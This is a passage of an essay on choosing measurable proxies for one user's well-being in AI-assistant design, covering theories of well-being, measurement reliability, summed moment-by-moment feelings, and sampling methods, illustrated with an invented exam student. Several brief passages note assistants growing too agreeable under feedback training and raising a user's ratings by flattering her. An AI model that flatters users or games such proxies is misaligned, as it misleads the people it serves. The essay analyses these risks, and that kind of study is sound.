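# Choosing measurable proxies for an individual user's well-being

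## What it takes to measure one person's well-being

Well-being is how well a life is going for the person living it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, philosophers use the word for whatever is good for someone in itself, which excludes things like money that are good only for what they bring. The word also covers what is bad for a person, so someone in constant agony has negative well-being.

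Nobody can observe a person's well-being directly, so anyone who wants to raise it relies on a proxy, an observable quantity that stands in for it. Economists long ago settled on people's choices as their proxy, partly because pleasure and pain are so hard to measure. Statistics offices ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. Makers of AI assistants now face a narrower version of the problem, because an assistant talks to one person at a time and they need to know whether that person is better off. The main candidate proxies are feelings sampled in the moment, the memory of an experience, overall life satisfaction, separate scores for several parts of a good life, and what the person later regrets or endorses.

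### Well-being, its measures and the training target

Developers train assistants on signals that they can collect quickly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare candidate answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this works when success is immediately visible, as when code runs, but much less well when people bring an assistant their relationships and hard decisions. One of their examples is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Answering that the other person is probably just busy may be fine each time, but repeating it over weeks can delay an honest look at the situation. Raters who judge each answer separately can't detect that effect.

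Apart from the delay, it is very hard to tell which of three hundred answers over two months made a user happier or sadder. Engineers call this the credit-assignment problem. Anderson and colleagues expect training to drift toward whatever signal is plentiful, such as approval at the end of a turn.

It helps to distinguish well-being itself from a measure of it, and both from a target, the number that developers train the system to raise. Medical researchers already distinguish what they are measuring from the measure. Mokkink, Prinsen and colleagues (2016), in *The COnsensus-based Standards for the selection of health Measurement INstruments (COSMIN)*, tell researchers to define what they want to measure before choosing how to measure it, because people may otherwise mean different things by the same term. Even "disability" has a broad definition and a narrow one.

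Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, worked through all three on Twitter. They treated the value of a tweet to a user as a hidden yes-or-no variable, and clicks, replies and retweets as evidence about it. To connect this variable to observable behaviour, they chose one strong signal, the "See less often" button, and assumed that users do not value tweets on which they press it. The model could then estimate the probability that a user values a tweet, given everything the user did with it. In the fitted model, a retweet was stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply was stronger than a click. The estimated probability is a measure, and it becomes a target once the platform ranks tweets by it. What "value" means here depends heavily on the choice of button, which the designer has to judge and cannot learn from the data.

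A company's measures can differ from the well-being it aims for. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) gives the aim as helping users thrive, and lists among its measures whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly. OpenAI also admits there that an update earlier that year had made the model too agreeable. It withdrew the update, changed how it used feedback, and promised to better measure long-term usefulness as well as whether users liked an answer in the moment. Return visits are an ambiguous sign, since people return to both useful tools and bad habits. The Hume Initiative's *Measuring Well-being*, a set of guidelines for AI that responds to emotion, ranks user satisfaction among its less direct measures for a similar reason, and asks developers to think of satisfied tobacco customers. Even a decent measure may stop tracking well-being once a system optimizes it, a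 problem known as Goodhart's law.

### Three families of theory

Which proxy looks natural depends on what one thinks well-being is. Philosophers usually sort the answers into three families.

Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. On this view, the natural way to measure well-being is to sample a person's affect (how pleasant or unpleasant they feel at a given time) often and add up the results.

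Desire theories hold that a life goes well when the person actually gets what they want, not when they merely believe they have. One version counts only desires about one's life as a whole, and Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) suggests treating life satisfaction as a sum of those desires. Another version counts what the person would want if fully informed, and the closest observable proxy is probably their regret or endorsement after they learn the facts.

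Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge or health, make a life better even if the person neither enjoys nor wants them. The natural measure for these theories is a flourishing profile, which scores each part separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects them with the psychologist Martin Seligman's list of positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment.

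Measures of well-being match theories of well-being less closely than they seem to. A satisfaction question measures whether someone believes their desires have come true, but a desire theorist cares whether they actually have. Similarly, a health question on a flourishing scale measures what people believe about their health, and they can be wrong. No family of theories corresponds to remembered experience. A hedonist can use it only as evidence of past pleasure, or count the pleasure of remembering.

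The choice of theory may not matter much for many decisions. Happier Lives Institute points out that a person who is happy, successful, wise and loved does well on every plausible theory, and that the same things tend to be good for people whether judged by momentary feelings or by life satisfaction. There are exceptions, such as a high income, which improves satisfaction more than feelings.

### Validity, reliability and sensitivity to change

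Validity is the degree to which an instrument measures what it is supposed to measure, and reliability is the degree to which its scores are free from error. In classical test theory, every score is a true score plus an error. The true score is only the average the instrument would give over endless repetitions, so a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is perfectly reliable.

Sensitivity to change, which the medical literature calls responsiveness, is a measure's ability to detect change over time in what it measures. Mokkink, Terwee and colleagues (2010), in *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies*, report how a panel of 43 experts agreed on this definition for health questionnaires. The panel considered responsiveness a form of validity that applies to the difference between two scores instead of to a single score. It also agreed that self-reports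 have no gold standard, except when a shortened questionnaire can be checked against its long version. Researchers therefore have to make predictions in advance and see whether they hold. One team working with patients who were losing their sight predicted that changes on its questionnaire would follow changes on another vision questionnaire more closely than changes in measured eyesight. Measures of well-being also lack a gold standard, and may be even harder to test.

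A scale can rank people well and still be nearly useless for tracking changes in any one of them. Suppose four people have usual levels of 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a 100-point scale. Each person's true level varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 3 points, and random measurement error has a standard deviation of 5. The variance is then 500 between the usual levels, 9 from daily changes and 25 from error. On any one day, true differences account for 509/534 of the variance in the group's scores, or about 95 percent, so the scale will almost always rank the four correctly. But if we follow only the person at 60 for a month, the differences between people no longer count, and true changes account for only 9/34 of the variance in her scores, or about 26 percent. If she improves by 3 points between two readings, the scale may easily show a decline.

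The scale and its error are unchanged. Real data show the same pattern, though less starkly. In *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students*, reliability for positive feelings was 0.99 for differences between students and 0.48 for changes within each student.

A scale with coarse steps can also miss change. *How discriminating are discriminative instruments?* (Hankins, 2008) gives an invented example in which ten people fill in two five-point scales. The scales agree well, with a correlation of 0.83, but one gives eight of the ten people the lowest score, 1, and makes only 42.5 percent of the distinctions it could make, against 92.5 percent for the other. Hankins was concerned with telling people apart, but a person whose life improved within the range covered by the bottom step would also keep scoring 1.

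*Responsiveness* (2005) provides evidence on the other side. It compared how consistent a scale's items are with one another, a common index of reliability, with how large a change the scale registered. On three health questionnaires the two rose almost together, with rank correlations from 0.90 to 1.00. This is not surprising, because less noise improves both. The paper measured change as the average change in a group divided by the spread of the changes. The expert panel that Mokkink and colleagues describe rejected this index as a test of an instrument because it depends on how much the patients happened to change. It is also a group average, in which individual errors largely cancel.

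### Comparing people and following one person

Most of what psychologists know about well-being scales comes from comparing people with one another. Lundh (2023) argues in *Person, Population, Mechanism* that researchers often start with a question about individuals, answer it with statistics about a population, and then discuss the result as if it were about individuals. Inferring from a population to an individual is safe only under strict conditions. Lundh cites work by Fisher and others on six datasets, in which the variation within individuals was up to four times as large as the variation between them. Fear and avoidance always went together across people, but the link varied a great deal within individuals, and a few were more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid of it.

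The same could happen with an assistant. The users who chat with it most might be the loneliest, even if one particular user is less lonely on the evenings when she chats. We can learn how her loneliness varies with chatting only from her own record.

Official surveys measure averages, so one respondent's untypical day matters little. OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), which advises national statistics offices, calls for at least 2,000 respondents and ideally 5,000 or more. For feelings, it prefers questions about the last 24 hours or less, since memory distorts longer periods. An annex explains that OECD dropped three such questions from its short core set partly because that day may be untypical, and only a large sample makes up for this. An assistant with one user can only collect data on more of that user's days, which takes the user's time and patience.

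### Five signals

The five signals differ in substance as well as wording. The questions below are examples, and the last column names the person whose standard decides what counts as a good answer.

| Signal | Question asked | Period covered | When it is asked | Who sets the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings in the moment | How pleasant or unpleasant do you feel right now? | The present moment | Several times a day | The user, by how the moment feels |
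| Remembered experience | Looking back, how good or bad was it? | One episode, such as a month of study | After the episode | The user, from memory |
| Life satisfaction | How satisfied are you with your life overall? | Life as a whole at present | Every few weeks or months | The user, by criteria of their own |
| Flourishing profile | How are your health, your relationships, your sense of meaning? | Each part of life at present | Every few weeks or months | The designers choose the parts; the user scores them |
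| Stated regret or endorsement | Knowing what you know now, are you glad you did this? | One choice or interaction and what came of it | Days to months later | The user, with hindsight |

### An invented exam student

Suppose a user named Ruth is preparing for a hard actuarial exam, and an assistant sets her practice problems and explains her mistakes. She lives alone and also chats with it in the evenings for company. She answers all five kinds of question, on scales from 0 to 10, about the month before she started using the assistant and about her first month with it.

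| Signal | Month before | Month with the assistant | Taken alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings in the moment, average | 6.0 | 5.4 | A worse month |
| Remembered experience of the month | 6 | 8 | A better month |
| Life satisfaction | 7 | 7 | No difference |
| Flourishing profile | Accomplishment 5, meaning 6, health 6, relationships 7 | Accomplishment 8, meaning 7, health 5, relationships 5 | Gains in work, losses elsewhere |
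| Stated regret or endorsement | Not asked | Glad of the study help; wishes she had spent fewer evenings chatting | Half a success |

These readings could all be correct. Ruth was studying at 40 percent of the prompts, with an average of 4.0, chatting at 15 percent, with an average of 7.2, and doing other things at the remaining 45 percent, with an average of 6.0. Her overall average was 5.4. Most of the fall comes from the extra hours of study, which she would have needed for the exam anyway. She remembers the month more favorably, perhaps because she passed a full practice paper on the last day. The average of her flourishing scores rises only slightly, from 6.0 to 6.25, but it hides a two-point drop in relationships.

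The evening chats are hard to score because they were the most pleasant part of her days, yet she now regrets them. Training the assistant on her feelings in the moment would push it toward more of these chats, while training it on her hindsight would push it toward fewer. A hedonist might favor her feelings in the moment, unless missing those evenings with friends reduces her later pleasure by more than the chats added. An objective-list theorist would have to decide how many points of accomplishment make up for two lost points of friendship, which the scale doesn't specify.

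Even if all five readings agreed perfectly, we couldn't tell whether the assistant was responsible, because nobody knows how Ruth's month would have gone without it. The Hume Initiative recommends experiments that compare randomly chosen groups of users, which would measure the effect on an average user. Ruth could run a small trial of how she spends her evenings, chatting with the assistant in some weeks and seeing friends in others. She can't do the same with the study help, because what she learns one week stays with her the next.

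## The case for adding up moment-by-moment feelings

Ruth's average for feelings in the moment fell from 6.0 to 5.4 after she got the assistant. To treat that drop as a loss, we need a reason to think that feelings can be added up and that the sum matters. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) gives the most careful argument that they can be added up. The title refers to Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century philosopher who used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain. Economists now use the word for the weight an outcome has in someone's choices. They switched partly because they reasoned that rational people who want to enjoy themselves will choose whatever they enjoy most, so their choices already contain all the information about their enjoyment.

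### Five meanings of utility

Kahneman and colleagues answer by imagining a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him a painful shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't care which toaster he uses.

The example separates five meanings of "utility". Instant utility is how pleasant or unpleasant one moment is, and the patient's drops sharply when he gets the shock. Total utility is the sum of instant utility over an episode, so it is lower for his breakfast with the left-hand toaster. Remembered utility is his later judgement of the episode, predicted utility is how good he expects the next one to be, and decision utility is the weight we can infer from his choices. The last three are the same for both toasters, because he remembers no shock, expects none and has no preference.

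People with normal memories can make similar choices. In experiments with painfully cold water, most chose to repeat the trial that contained more pain.

### From moments to a total

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "psychophysical machine" that would continually record a person's pleasure as a curve. The person's happiness between two times would be the area between the curve and the zero line. Kahneman and colleagues worked out the assumptions under which this kind of area is the right measure.

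The readings must let us compare any two moments, and they need a recognizable neutral point, like "neither hot nor cold" for temperature. Ruth's 0-to-10 scale doesn't mark one. If her neutral point is 5, an extra waking hour at 4 makes her day slightly worse, but adding up the raw numbers would make it look better.

The theory then needs three axioms. Adding a neutral stretch to an experience doesn't change its total utility. Raising the feeling at any moment never lowers the total. And replacing one part of an experience with a better part improves the whole, whatever comes before or after it. Given a technical condition about continuity, these axioms hold exactly when total utility ranks experiences by

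total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is instant utility at time t, and v is a function that assigns a value to each level of feeling. This value never falls as the feeling improves, and it is zero at the neutral level.

Take two three-hour evenings, with a constant feeling in each hour, on a scale from −5 to +5 where 0 is neutral.

| Evening | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Total if v leaves ratings unchanged | Total if v turns +4 into 8 |
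|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | −1 | −1 | +4 | 2 | 6 |
| Uneven, reversed | +4 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 6 |
| Steady | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 | 3 |

If we add the ratings unchanged, the steady evening is better, by 3 to 2. But if someone thinks an hour at +4 is worth eight hours at +1 rather than four, the uneven evening is better, by 6 to 3. Both versions of v satisfy the axioms. The theorem guarantees that some v exists, but somebody has to choose it by judging how much time at one level makes up for time at another.

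Cardinal measurement removes this freedom. A scale is cardinal if equal steps on it stand for equal differences in feeling. Kahneman and colleagues express this as a further axiom, under which raising two experiences by the same amount for the same length of time doesn't change their ranking. Suppose two experiences are identical, each an hour at +3 followed by a neutral hour. If we raise the first hour of one by a point and the second hour of the other by a point, the axiom implies that they still tie. An hour at +4 plus a neutral hour is therefore worth the same as an hour at +3 plus an hour at +1. Repeating the step shows that an hour at +4 is worth four hours at +1. Total utility is then the area under the curve, as Edgeworth imagined.

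Anyone who averages a person's ratings normally assumes that the ratings do more than rank moments from worst to best. If Ruth's ratings only rank her moments, her second month is clearly worse than her first only if, for every level on the scale, she spent no more of her time above it than in the first month. Her very pleasant evening chats may well break that condition by adding to her time near the top of the scale.

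The table also shows that the uneven evening has the same value in reverse. The first axiom implies that an hour at +4 is worth the same whether two neutral hours come before or after it, so its position makes no difference. The third implies that its contribution doesn't depend on the hours around it. The total is therefore a sum of separate contributions, so the order of the hours doesn't change it.

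Adding up feelings relies on the axiom that their order doesn't matter. The order of events does matter, since tennis is much less fun straight after a large lunch, but Kahneman and Riis reply in *Living, and thinking about it* that this is because it changes the feelings, which are what we add up. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, objects with the example of a football game and a beer. If John plays first, he rates the game 6 and the beer 7, for a total of 13. If he drinks first, he rates the beer 5 and the game −3, for a total of 2. I don't think this refutes the axiom, because the two afternoons contain different feelings and the theory correctly ranks the first one higher.

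### Reports that need no memory

The best reason to prefer momentary feelings to the other signals is that Ruth can report how she feels right now without recalling or summarizing anything. To answer a question about her whole month, she has to retrieve a great many moments and combine them sensibly. Kahneman and Riis estimate that a waking day contains about 20,000 moments of up to three seconds each, nearly all of which are forgotten. They describe a music lover who listens happily to a long symphony until a scratch on the disc makes a shocking noise near the end. He may say that the noise ruined the whole experience, but it ruined only his memory of it, since he had already enjoyed the preceding half hour.

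Momentary reports also avoid general self-assessment, which habits of modesty or complaint may influence. Kahneman and Riis cite a study by Oishi in which Japanese-American students reported lower well-being than white American students when they looked back, but about the same well-being in the moment. This suggests that at least some of the gap came from how the students evaluated their experiences. Such habits can still affect momentary reports, and Kahneman and Riis proposed checking the reports against brain recordings.

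Adding up feelings also gives duration its proper weight. If a habit brings one hour of pleasure and four hours of discomfort, the total is positive only if the pleasure is, on average, more than four times as strong as the discomfort. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that addicts who don't regret their addiction are neglecting how long each feeling lasts.

### When experience is the right criterion

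Kahneman and colleagues limited their theory from the start to cases where "a separate value judgment" has already made experience the criterion. They thought this was true of some outcomes but not all. The axioms specify how to add up feelings but give no reason to think that feelings are what matters.

Read (2024) asks in *Back to Kahneman* when anyone could make that judgement with confidence. One of his conditions is that the measure captures everything a person feels at the time. Party guests asked how happy they are may report only their enjoyment of the party and leave out their worry about a medical test. Patients who rated their pain during a colonoscopy may also have felt fear, hope or curiosity.

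Read's other condition is that the episode is independent of the rest of the person's life. A party begins to affect someone's feelings when the invitation arrives, and good memories of it can last for years. Read had a painful colonoscopy as a PhD student and still doubles up in fear when he recalls it. He couldn't think of any episode that would add the same amount to every life. He provisionally concludes that the theory may apply to very few cases or none, unless we measure a whole life.

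This is a serious problem for anyone who stops recording early. It is less of a problem for the axioms, which allow an event to affect later feelings as long as those feelings are included in the sum. Ruth's total for one month is a poor measure of the study help because it leaves out how passing the exam affects her feelings over the next ten years. But Read's condition is stricter than many comparisons require. We can use one-month totals to choose between two ways of explaining the same problem as long as their later effects are about equal, even if neither explanation is independent of the rest of her life.

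### The experience machine

Even a complete record of a person's feelings over a whole life might leave out something important. *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) describes a machine that can give people any experience they want. Someone using it floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, convinced she is writing a great novel or making a friend. If only feelings matter, we should plug in for life. Nozick thinks we would refuse, because we want to actually do things, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in contact with a reality that people didn't build.

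Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, attributes refusals to enter Nozick's experience machine to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. In his reversed version, you learn that your present life is already taking place in a machine, and you must choose between returning to it and staying in a slightly duller reality. Far more people choose the machine in this version. Weijers also cites small surveys by De Brigard, in which nearly all participants chose the machine when they imagined that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison. Participants who imagined that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco split evenly. If people cared about reality as much as Nozick thought, a large majority should have chosen the real life in Monaco.

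So the refusals are weaker evidence against hedonism than many philosophers have assumed. However, status quo bias doesn't explain our reaction to another of Nozick's examples, from 1989. A man believes that critics admire his art, that his partner is faithful and that his children love him. They are all pretending, and he never finds out. Few of us would want this life for our children, however good it felt, and the example doesn't involve leaving a familiar life. The man's momentary ratings could be the same as those of someone whose family really loved him. An assistant could similarly raise a user's ratings by flattering her.

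Nozick also objected to ignoring order. He thought most people would prefer a life of steadily rising happiness to a falling one with the same total, and would even give up some happiness to have it. This is a harder case than lunch and tennis because it concerns the order of the feelings themselves. Kahneman and Riis, by contrast, consider a 60-year-old woman about whom they know only that her thirties and forties differed greatly in happiness, and they see no compelling reason to care which decade was happier. I doubt any experiment could settle this. But a designer can at least keep the whole series of ratings as well as the sum, since ratings that climb steadily from 4 to 8 over a month have the same sum as ratings that fall steadily from 8 to 4.

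Adding up feelings also gives strange results for very long lives. Kraut (2024) discusses "McTaggart's oyster", a creature that feels no pain and only the mildest pleasure. If it lives long enough, perhaps for thousands of years, its total exceeds that of the best human life. With cardinal ratings this is unavoidable, because any positive rating, sustained for long enough, adds up to more than any fixed total. With ordinal ratings, one could choose a v that gives the mildest pleasures no value. Within a human life, enough hours of mildly pleasant television can also outweigh a wedding day.

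### Worthwhile pain and felt purpose

Some pain is worth having because it leads to better feelings later, and a long enough record would include them. Mitrouchev quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's list of reasons for choosing the worse of two pains. One is to toughen oneself against later pain, which may still improve the total, but another is penance, which isn't meant to. Read's example is the Vincent van Gogh of myth, who struggled all his life without reward. He might still have preferred that life to a happy but unremarkable one, even if he felt worse throughout.

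In *Happiness by Design*, Dolan offers a reply that still counts only feelings. He treats purpose as something people feel, like pleasure, and not just as a judgement about their lives. Volunteering feels purposeful in a way that flicking through television channels doesn't. On this view, van Gogh's hours at the easel may have been much better than a record of pleasure alone would suggest. In the foreword, Kahneman calls this move bold and original, though he later doubted that people want momentary happiness at all.

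There is some evidence that felt purpose is distinct from pleasure. *The Measure Matters* (Dolan, Kudrna and Stone, 2016) analysed a survey in which 21,736 US residents rated activities from the previous day, usually three each. Differences in meaning accounted for 16 percent of the variation in happiness and only 1 percent of the variation in negative feelings such as stress and sadness. But the survey asked people how happy they *felt* and how meaningful they *considered* what they were doing, and the second question invites a judgement rather than a report of feeling. *Have a good day!* (Kreiss and Schnell, 2022) came closer to measuring feelings in the moment by prompting 62 students five times a day for a week to rate how pleasant and how meaningful their current activity was, though rating meaning may still require some reflection.

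Felt purpose doesn't answer the experience machine objection, because the machine could supply that feeling too. *Book review* (2017), a blog post about Dolan's book, also objects that he never explicitly argues for counting some states of mind as happiness and not others.

The more practical difficulty is that the 1997 theory requires one number for each moment, and Dolan has two, one for pleasure and one for purpose. Suppose an hour of study gives Ruth −1 for pleasure and +3 for purpose, while an hour of chatting gives her +2 for pleasure and 0 for purpose. If a point of purpose is worth a point of pleasure, the two hours tie at 2. If it is worth half a point, chatting scores higher, 2 to 0.5, and if it is worth two points, studying scores higher, 5 to 2. Dolan told LSE British Politics and Policy that his book never specifies this exchange rate, and that people probably muddle through.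 A developer who trains an assistant to raise the combined total has to pick a rate.

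## How to sample one person's feelings through the day

Ruth can't rate every moment of her day, so adding up her feelings means working from a sample. Psychologists have two main ways of taking one. In experience sampling, which medical researchers often call ecological momentary assessment, a phone prompts a person several times a day to report how they feel and what they are doing. In day reconstruction, the person divides the previous day into episodes and rates how they felt during each one.

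### Experience sampling

In *Comparability of Emotion Dynamics Derived From Ecological Momentary Assessments*, Schneider, Junghaenel and colleagues (2020) used a fairly typical procedure with 90 Americans aged 50 or over. Each participant first told an app the earliest and latest times of day it could prompt them. The app divided that period by six to get an average-sized gap, then waited a random 0.75 to 1.10 times that gap before each new prompt. For someone available from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., the gap was two hours, so prompts came 90 minutes to 2 hours 12 minutes apart. This spreads the prompts over the day but makes them hard to plan around.

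Participants had eight minutes to start answering, with a reminder halfway through. The app asked how happy and how dejected they had been feeling before the prompt, each on a slider from 0 to 100. It also asked where they were, who was with them and what physical symptoms they had. With six prompts a day for seven days, each person could answer 42 times.

Small details of this procedure affect the ratings. Asking how people felt just before the prompt helps keep annoyance at the phone out of the answer. A short response window stops people from waiting for a calmer and probably more pleasant moment, but they miss more prompts as a result.

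If the prompts fall evenly over the day, each answer stands for about the same amount of time, and a plain average of the answers estimates how the person felt over the whole day. If they fall unevenly, each rating needs a weight equal to the number of hours it stands for:

average feeling = sum of (hours × rating) ÷ total hours

Suppose Ruth answers four prompts in the first twelve hours of her waking day and another four in the last four hours. Her ratings average 5 in the first period and 7 in the second. The plain average is 6.0, but the average weighted by hours is (12 × 5 + 4 × 7) ÷ 16, or 5.5. An assistant that asked how she felt mainly when she opened a chat would also sample her day unevenly.

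### Day reconstruction

*The Day Reconstruction Method (DRM)* (Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues, 2004) contains the original questionnaire and its instructions. The respondent begins a private diary by writing down when she woke up and went to sleep. She then divides the day into episodes, like scenes in a film, and gives each a short name and approximate start and end times. Most episodes last between 15 minutes and two hours, and a new one begins when she changes her location, activity or company. She also notes what happened and how she felt, and she can be frank because she does not have to hand the diary in.

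She waits until then to open the form that the researchers will read. For each episode she reports the times, what she was doing, where she was and whom she was with. She then rates twelve feelings from 0 to 6, including "happy", "worried/anxious", "tired" and "impatient for it to end". The order matters because someone who knows the questions in advance may choose and remember her episodes differently. This precaution probably works only once per person, since Ruth would know the questions by her second reconstruction.

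The full set of materials takes 45 to 75 minutes to complete. That is one reason researchers have used the method mainly with small samples in richer countries, according to *Multi-Country Evaluation of Affective Experience*, which tested a shorter version in seven countries.

Here is an invented Saturday from Ruth's month with the assistant. Net feeling is the average of three pleasant ratings (happy, warm, enjoying myself) minus the average of six unpleasant ratings (frustrated, depressed, hassled, angry, worried, criticized).

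| Episode | Hours | Net feeling | Strongest pleasant rating | Strongest unpleasant rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | 1 | 2.0 | Enjoying myself, 4 | Worried, 3 |
| Practice problems | 3 | 1.0 | Enjoying myself, 3 | Frustrated, 4 |
| Lunch with a friend | 1 | 5.0 | Warm, 6 | None |
| Practice exam | 3 | −1.0 | Enjoying myself, 2 | Worried, 5 |
| Housework | 2 | 0.5 | Happy, 2 | Frustrated, 1 |
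| Dinner and television | 2 | 2.5 | Enjoying myself, 4 | Depressed, 3 |
| Chatting with the assistant | 2 | 4.0 | Warm, 5 | None |

During the practice problems, for example, she rated happiness 2, warmth 1 and enjoyment 3, which average 2. She rated frustration 4, worry 2 and the other four unpleasant feelings 0, which average 1. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a net feeling of 1.0.

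Multiplying each net feeling by its hours and adding the results gives 21. Dividing that by the 14 hours she was awake gives a duration-weighted average of 1.5. If we gave every episode the same weight, the average would be 2.0, because the one-hour lunch would count as much as the three-hour exam.

Kahneman and Krueger also proposed a simpler summary, the U-index, which is the share of time a person spends in a mainly unpleasant state. An episode counts as unpleasant if its strongest unpleasant feeling is rated higher than its strongest pleasant one. Ruth's practice problems and practice exam both meet this test, so her U-index is 6 hours out of 14, or 43 percent.

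Unlike an average, the U-index only requires Ruth to know which feeling was strongest within each episode, so it doesn't matter if a 4 on Saturday means something different from a 4 on Sunday. But it doesn't reflect most differences in intensity. If her worry during the exam fell from 5 to 3, her U-index would stay at 43 percent. The two summaries can also rank episodes differently. For example, the practice problems have a higher net feeling than the housework, but only the practice problems count as unpleasant.

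### How well the methods agree

*A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004) reported that day reconstructions by 909 employed women closely matched established results from experience sampling. But those established results came from other people, as Raynes and Dobkins (2025) point out in *Daily Mindfulness Components and State Affect*. The match therefore shows that the method can recover how feelings typically change over a day, but not that any one woman remembered her own day correctly.

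A better test is to have the same people use both methods. Lucas and colleagues had people rate the same moments both ways. Raynes and Dobkins group that study with four others and summarize the results as high agreement on average feelings and somewhat lower agreement on differences within a person.

Two sets of ratings agree more easily on the average than on individual moments, because errors cancel. Suppose Ruth rates four moments as 3, 7, 5 and 6 when they happen, and rates the same moments as 5, 5, 6 and 5 the next day. Both sets average 5.25, but the correlation between them is about −0.1. Her next-day ratings would give the day's average exactly, but would be useless for finding out whether studying felt worse than chatting.

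Most of the published figures concern differences between people. *Prevalence of Suicidal Ideation and Its Association with Positive Affect* describes a comparison by Dockray and colleagues, who followed 94 working women over work and leisure days. After correction for measurement error, correlations between the two methods ranged from 0.58 to 0.90 across people, so the raw correlations were lower. The two methods gave the same average happiness at almost every time of day but matched less closely for anger.

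Schneider and colleagues added a third method, a diary in which people rated the whole day each evening. Their participants answered the prompts and kept the diary for a week, and reconstructed one day of that week. The table gives correlations across the 90 participants. "Variability" is how widely a person's ratings spread around their own average, and "inertia" is how strongly one rating predicts the next.

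| Measure | Momentary reports and evening diary | Momentary reports and day reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Average happiness | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Average sadness | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Variability of happiness | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Variability of sadness | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Inertia of happiness | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Inertia of sadness | 0.17 | 0.26 |

All of these figures, including the ones for variability, describe differences between people. The variability figures show whether people with large swings by one method also have large swings by the other, but not whether the swings came at the same times.

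Seven evening diary answers ranked people by average happiness almost exactly as about thirty momentary answers did, which suggests that an evening diary could save users effort. However, the participants had also been rating their feelings all day, which may have made the evening question easier. Someone who answered only in the evening might answer less accurately.

Day reconstruction was at a disadvantage because it covered one day and the prompts covered seven. The correlations hardly changed when Schneider and colleagues used only the prompts from the reconstructed day, for the 71 people who had answered at least three that day. This is only weak evidence that the number of days made no difference, because an average of three to six ratings is noisy.

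The scales differed too. Each step on the reconstruction form's 0-to-6 scale covers about 14 points of the 0-to-100 slider, so a small dip in mood may not show up. That may partly explain why sadness varied less in the reconstructions, with an average standard deviation of 5.8 points against 9.1 for the prompts.

### Missed prompts, fatigue and careless answers

The same participants answered 71 percent of their prompts and 99 percent of their evening diaries. The missing 29 percent of prompts matter mainly because they were not missed at random. Participants were told not to answer while driving, and to answer only somewhere safe and private, so the record leaves out driving and probably contains too few moments in company.

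Ruth's month shows how much this can matter. Her true average was 5.4, held down by the 40 percent of her time spent studying. If she ignored half the prompts she got while studying and answered all the others, her completion rate would be a respectable 80 percent, but her average would be 5.7. More than half of the fall from the previous month's 6.0 would disappear.

An analyst can partly correct the average by weighting her ratings by how she spent her time. If her calendar or a reconstructed day shows that she studied for 40 percent of the time, the analyst can give the study ratings 40 percent of the weight, which brings the average back to 5.4. This works only if the study moments she rated were like the ones she skipped. If she ignores her phone mainly when she is stuck on a problem, the corrected average will still be too high.

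People also get tired of prompts. In *Scales, Reflections, and Conversations*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this with an app that sent at most four reminders a day, at times users chose. Each time slot opened an hour early and closed an hour late. Users could also record a feeling whenever they wanted, with a quick scale, a written reflection or a conversation with a language model. The team tried the app with 33 people for a week.

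Letting people choose when to log their feelings probably makes logging more bearable, but it changes what an average of the entries means. People are likely to choose convenient times and to add entries when something notable happens. These self-timed entries are still useful for explaining a bad afternoon, so the safest approach is to collect them but average only the responses to randomly timed prompts.

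Careless answers are hard to detect. Raynes and Dobkins excluded 46 of the 416 students in their day reconstruction study. Nineteen hadn't finished, nine had taken an unusual amount of time, two had failed attention checks, ten admitted that they hadn't answered honestly and attentively, and six had listed only one episode for a day. More students admitted to this than failed the checks, which suggests that check questions miss much of the carelessness. In one person's record, a long run of identical ratings could be a sign of carelessness, but it could also mean that her mood was steady.

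### Whether asking changes the feeling

A phone prompt at a bad time is annoying, and a person who reports her mood several times a day may start paying more attention to it. Either effect would make the record unrepresentative of her ordinary life. The increased attention to her mood could also continue after the study and help or harm her.

Raynes and Dobkins tested whether day reconstruction has a lasting effect on people. They expected a slight benefit, somewhat like that of keeping a journal. The 370 students who remained each took part in one of three versions of the study, only one of which involved reconstructing two days. All filled in questionnaires about general happiness and mindfulness before those two days, just after them and a week later. Reconstruction had no significant lasting benefit.

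This is reassuring for occasional use, with some reservations. The students chose which of the three versions to sign up for, so the comparison wasn't properly randomized, though the descriptions were very similar. The trial also lasted only two days. And because people reconstructing yesterday aren't interrupted, the study provides little evidence about the effect of prompts during the day. An assistant could test for that effect by randomly varying the number of prompts from week to week and checking whether the user's evening ratings change with it.

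### Smiles and AI interviewers

A device that could measure feelings without asking would avoid most of these problems. *Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being* (Poh, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google study of smiling as a possible measure. For a week, software on the phones of 233 American adults recorded eight-second clips of their faces during ordinary use. The participants knew about the recording but not that anyone would study their smiles. A neural network estimated the probability that the person was smiling in each of 405,448 clips, and the researchers compared each person's scores with their own average.

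Smiling was lowest on Mondays and highest on Sundays. Average smiling by day of the week correlated with happiness in a national poll at 0.92, and the hourly pattern correlated with earlier results from day reconstruction at 0.80.

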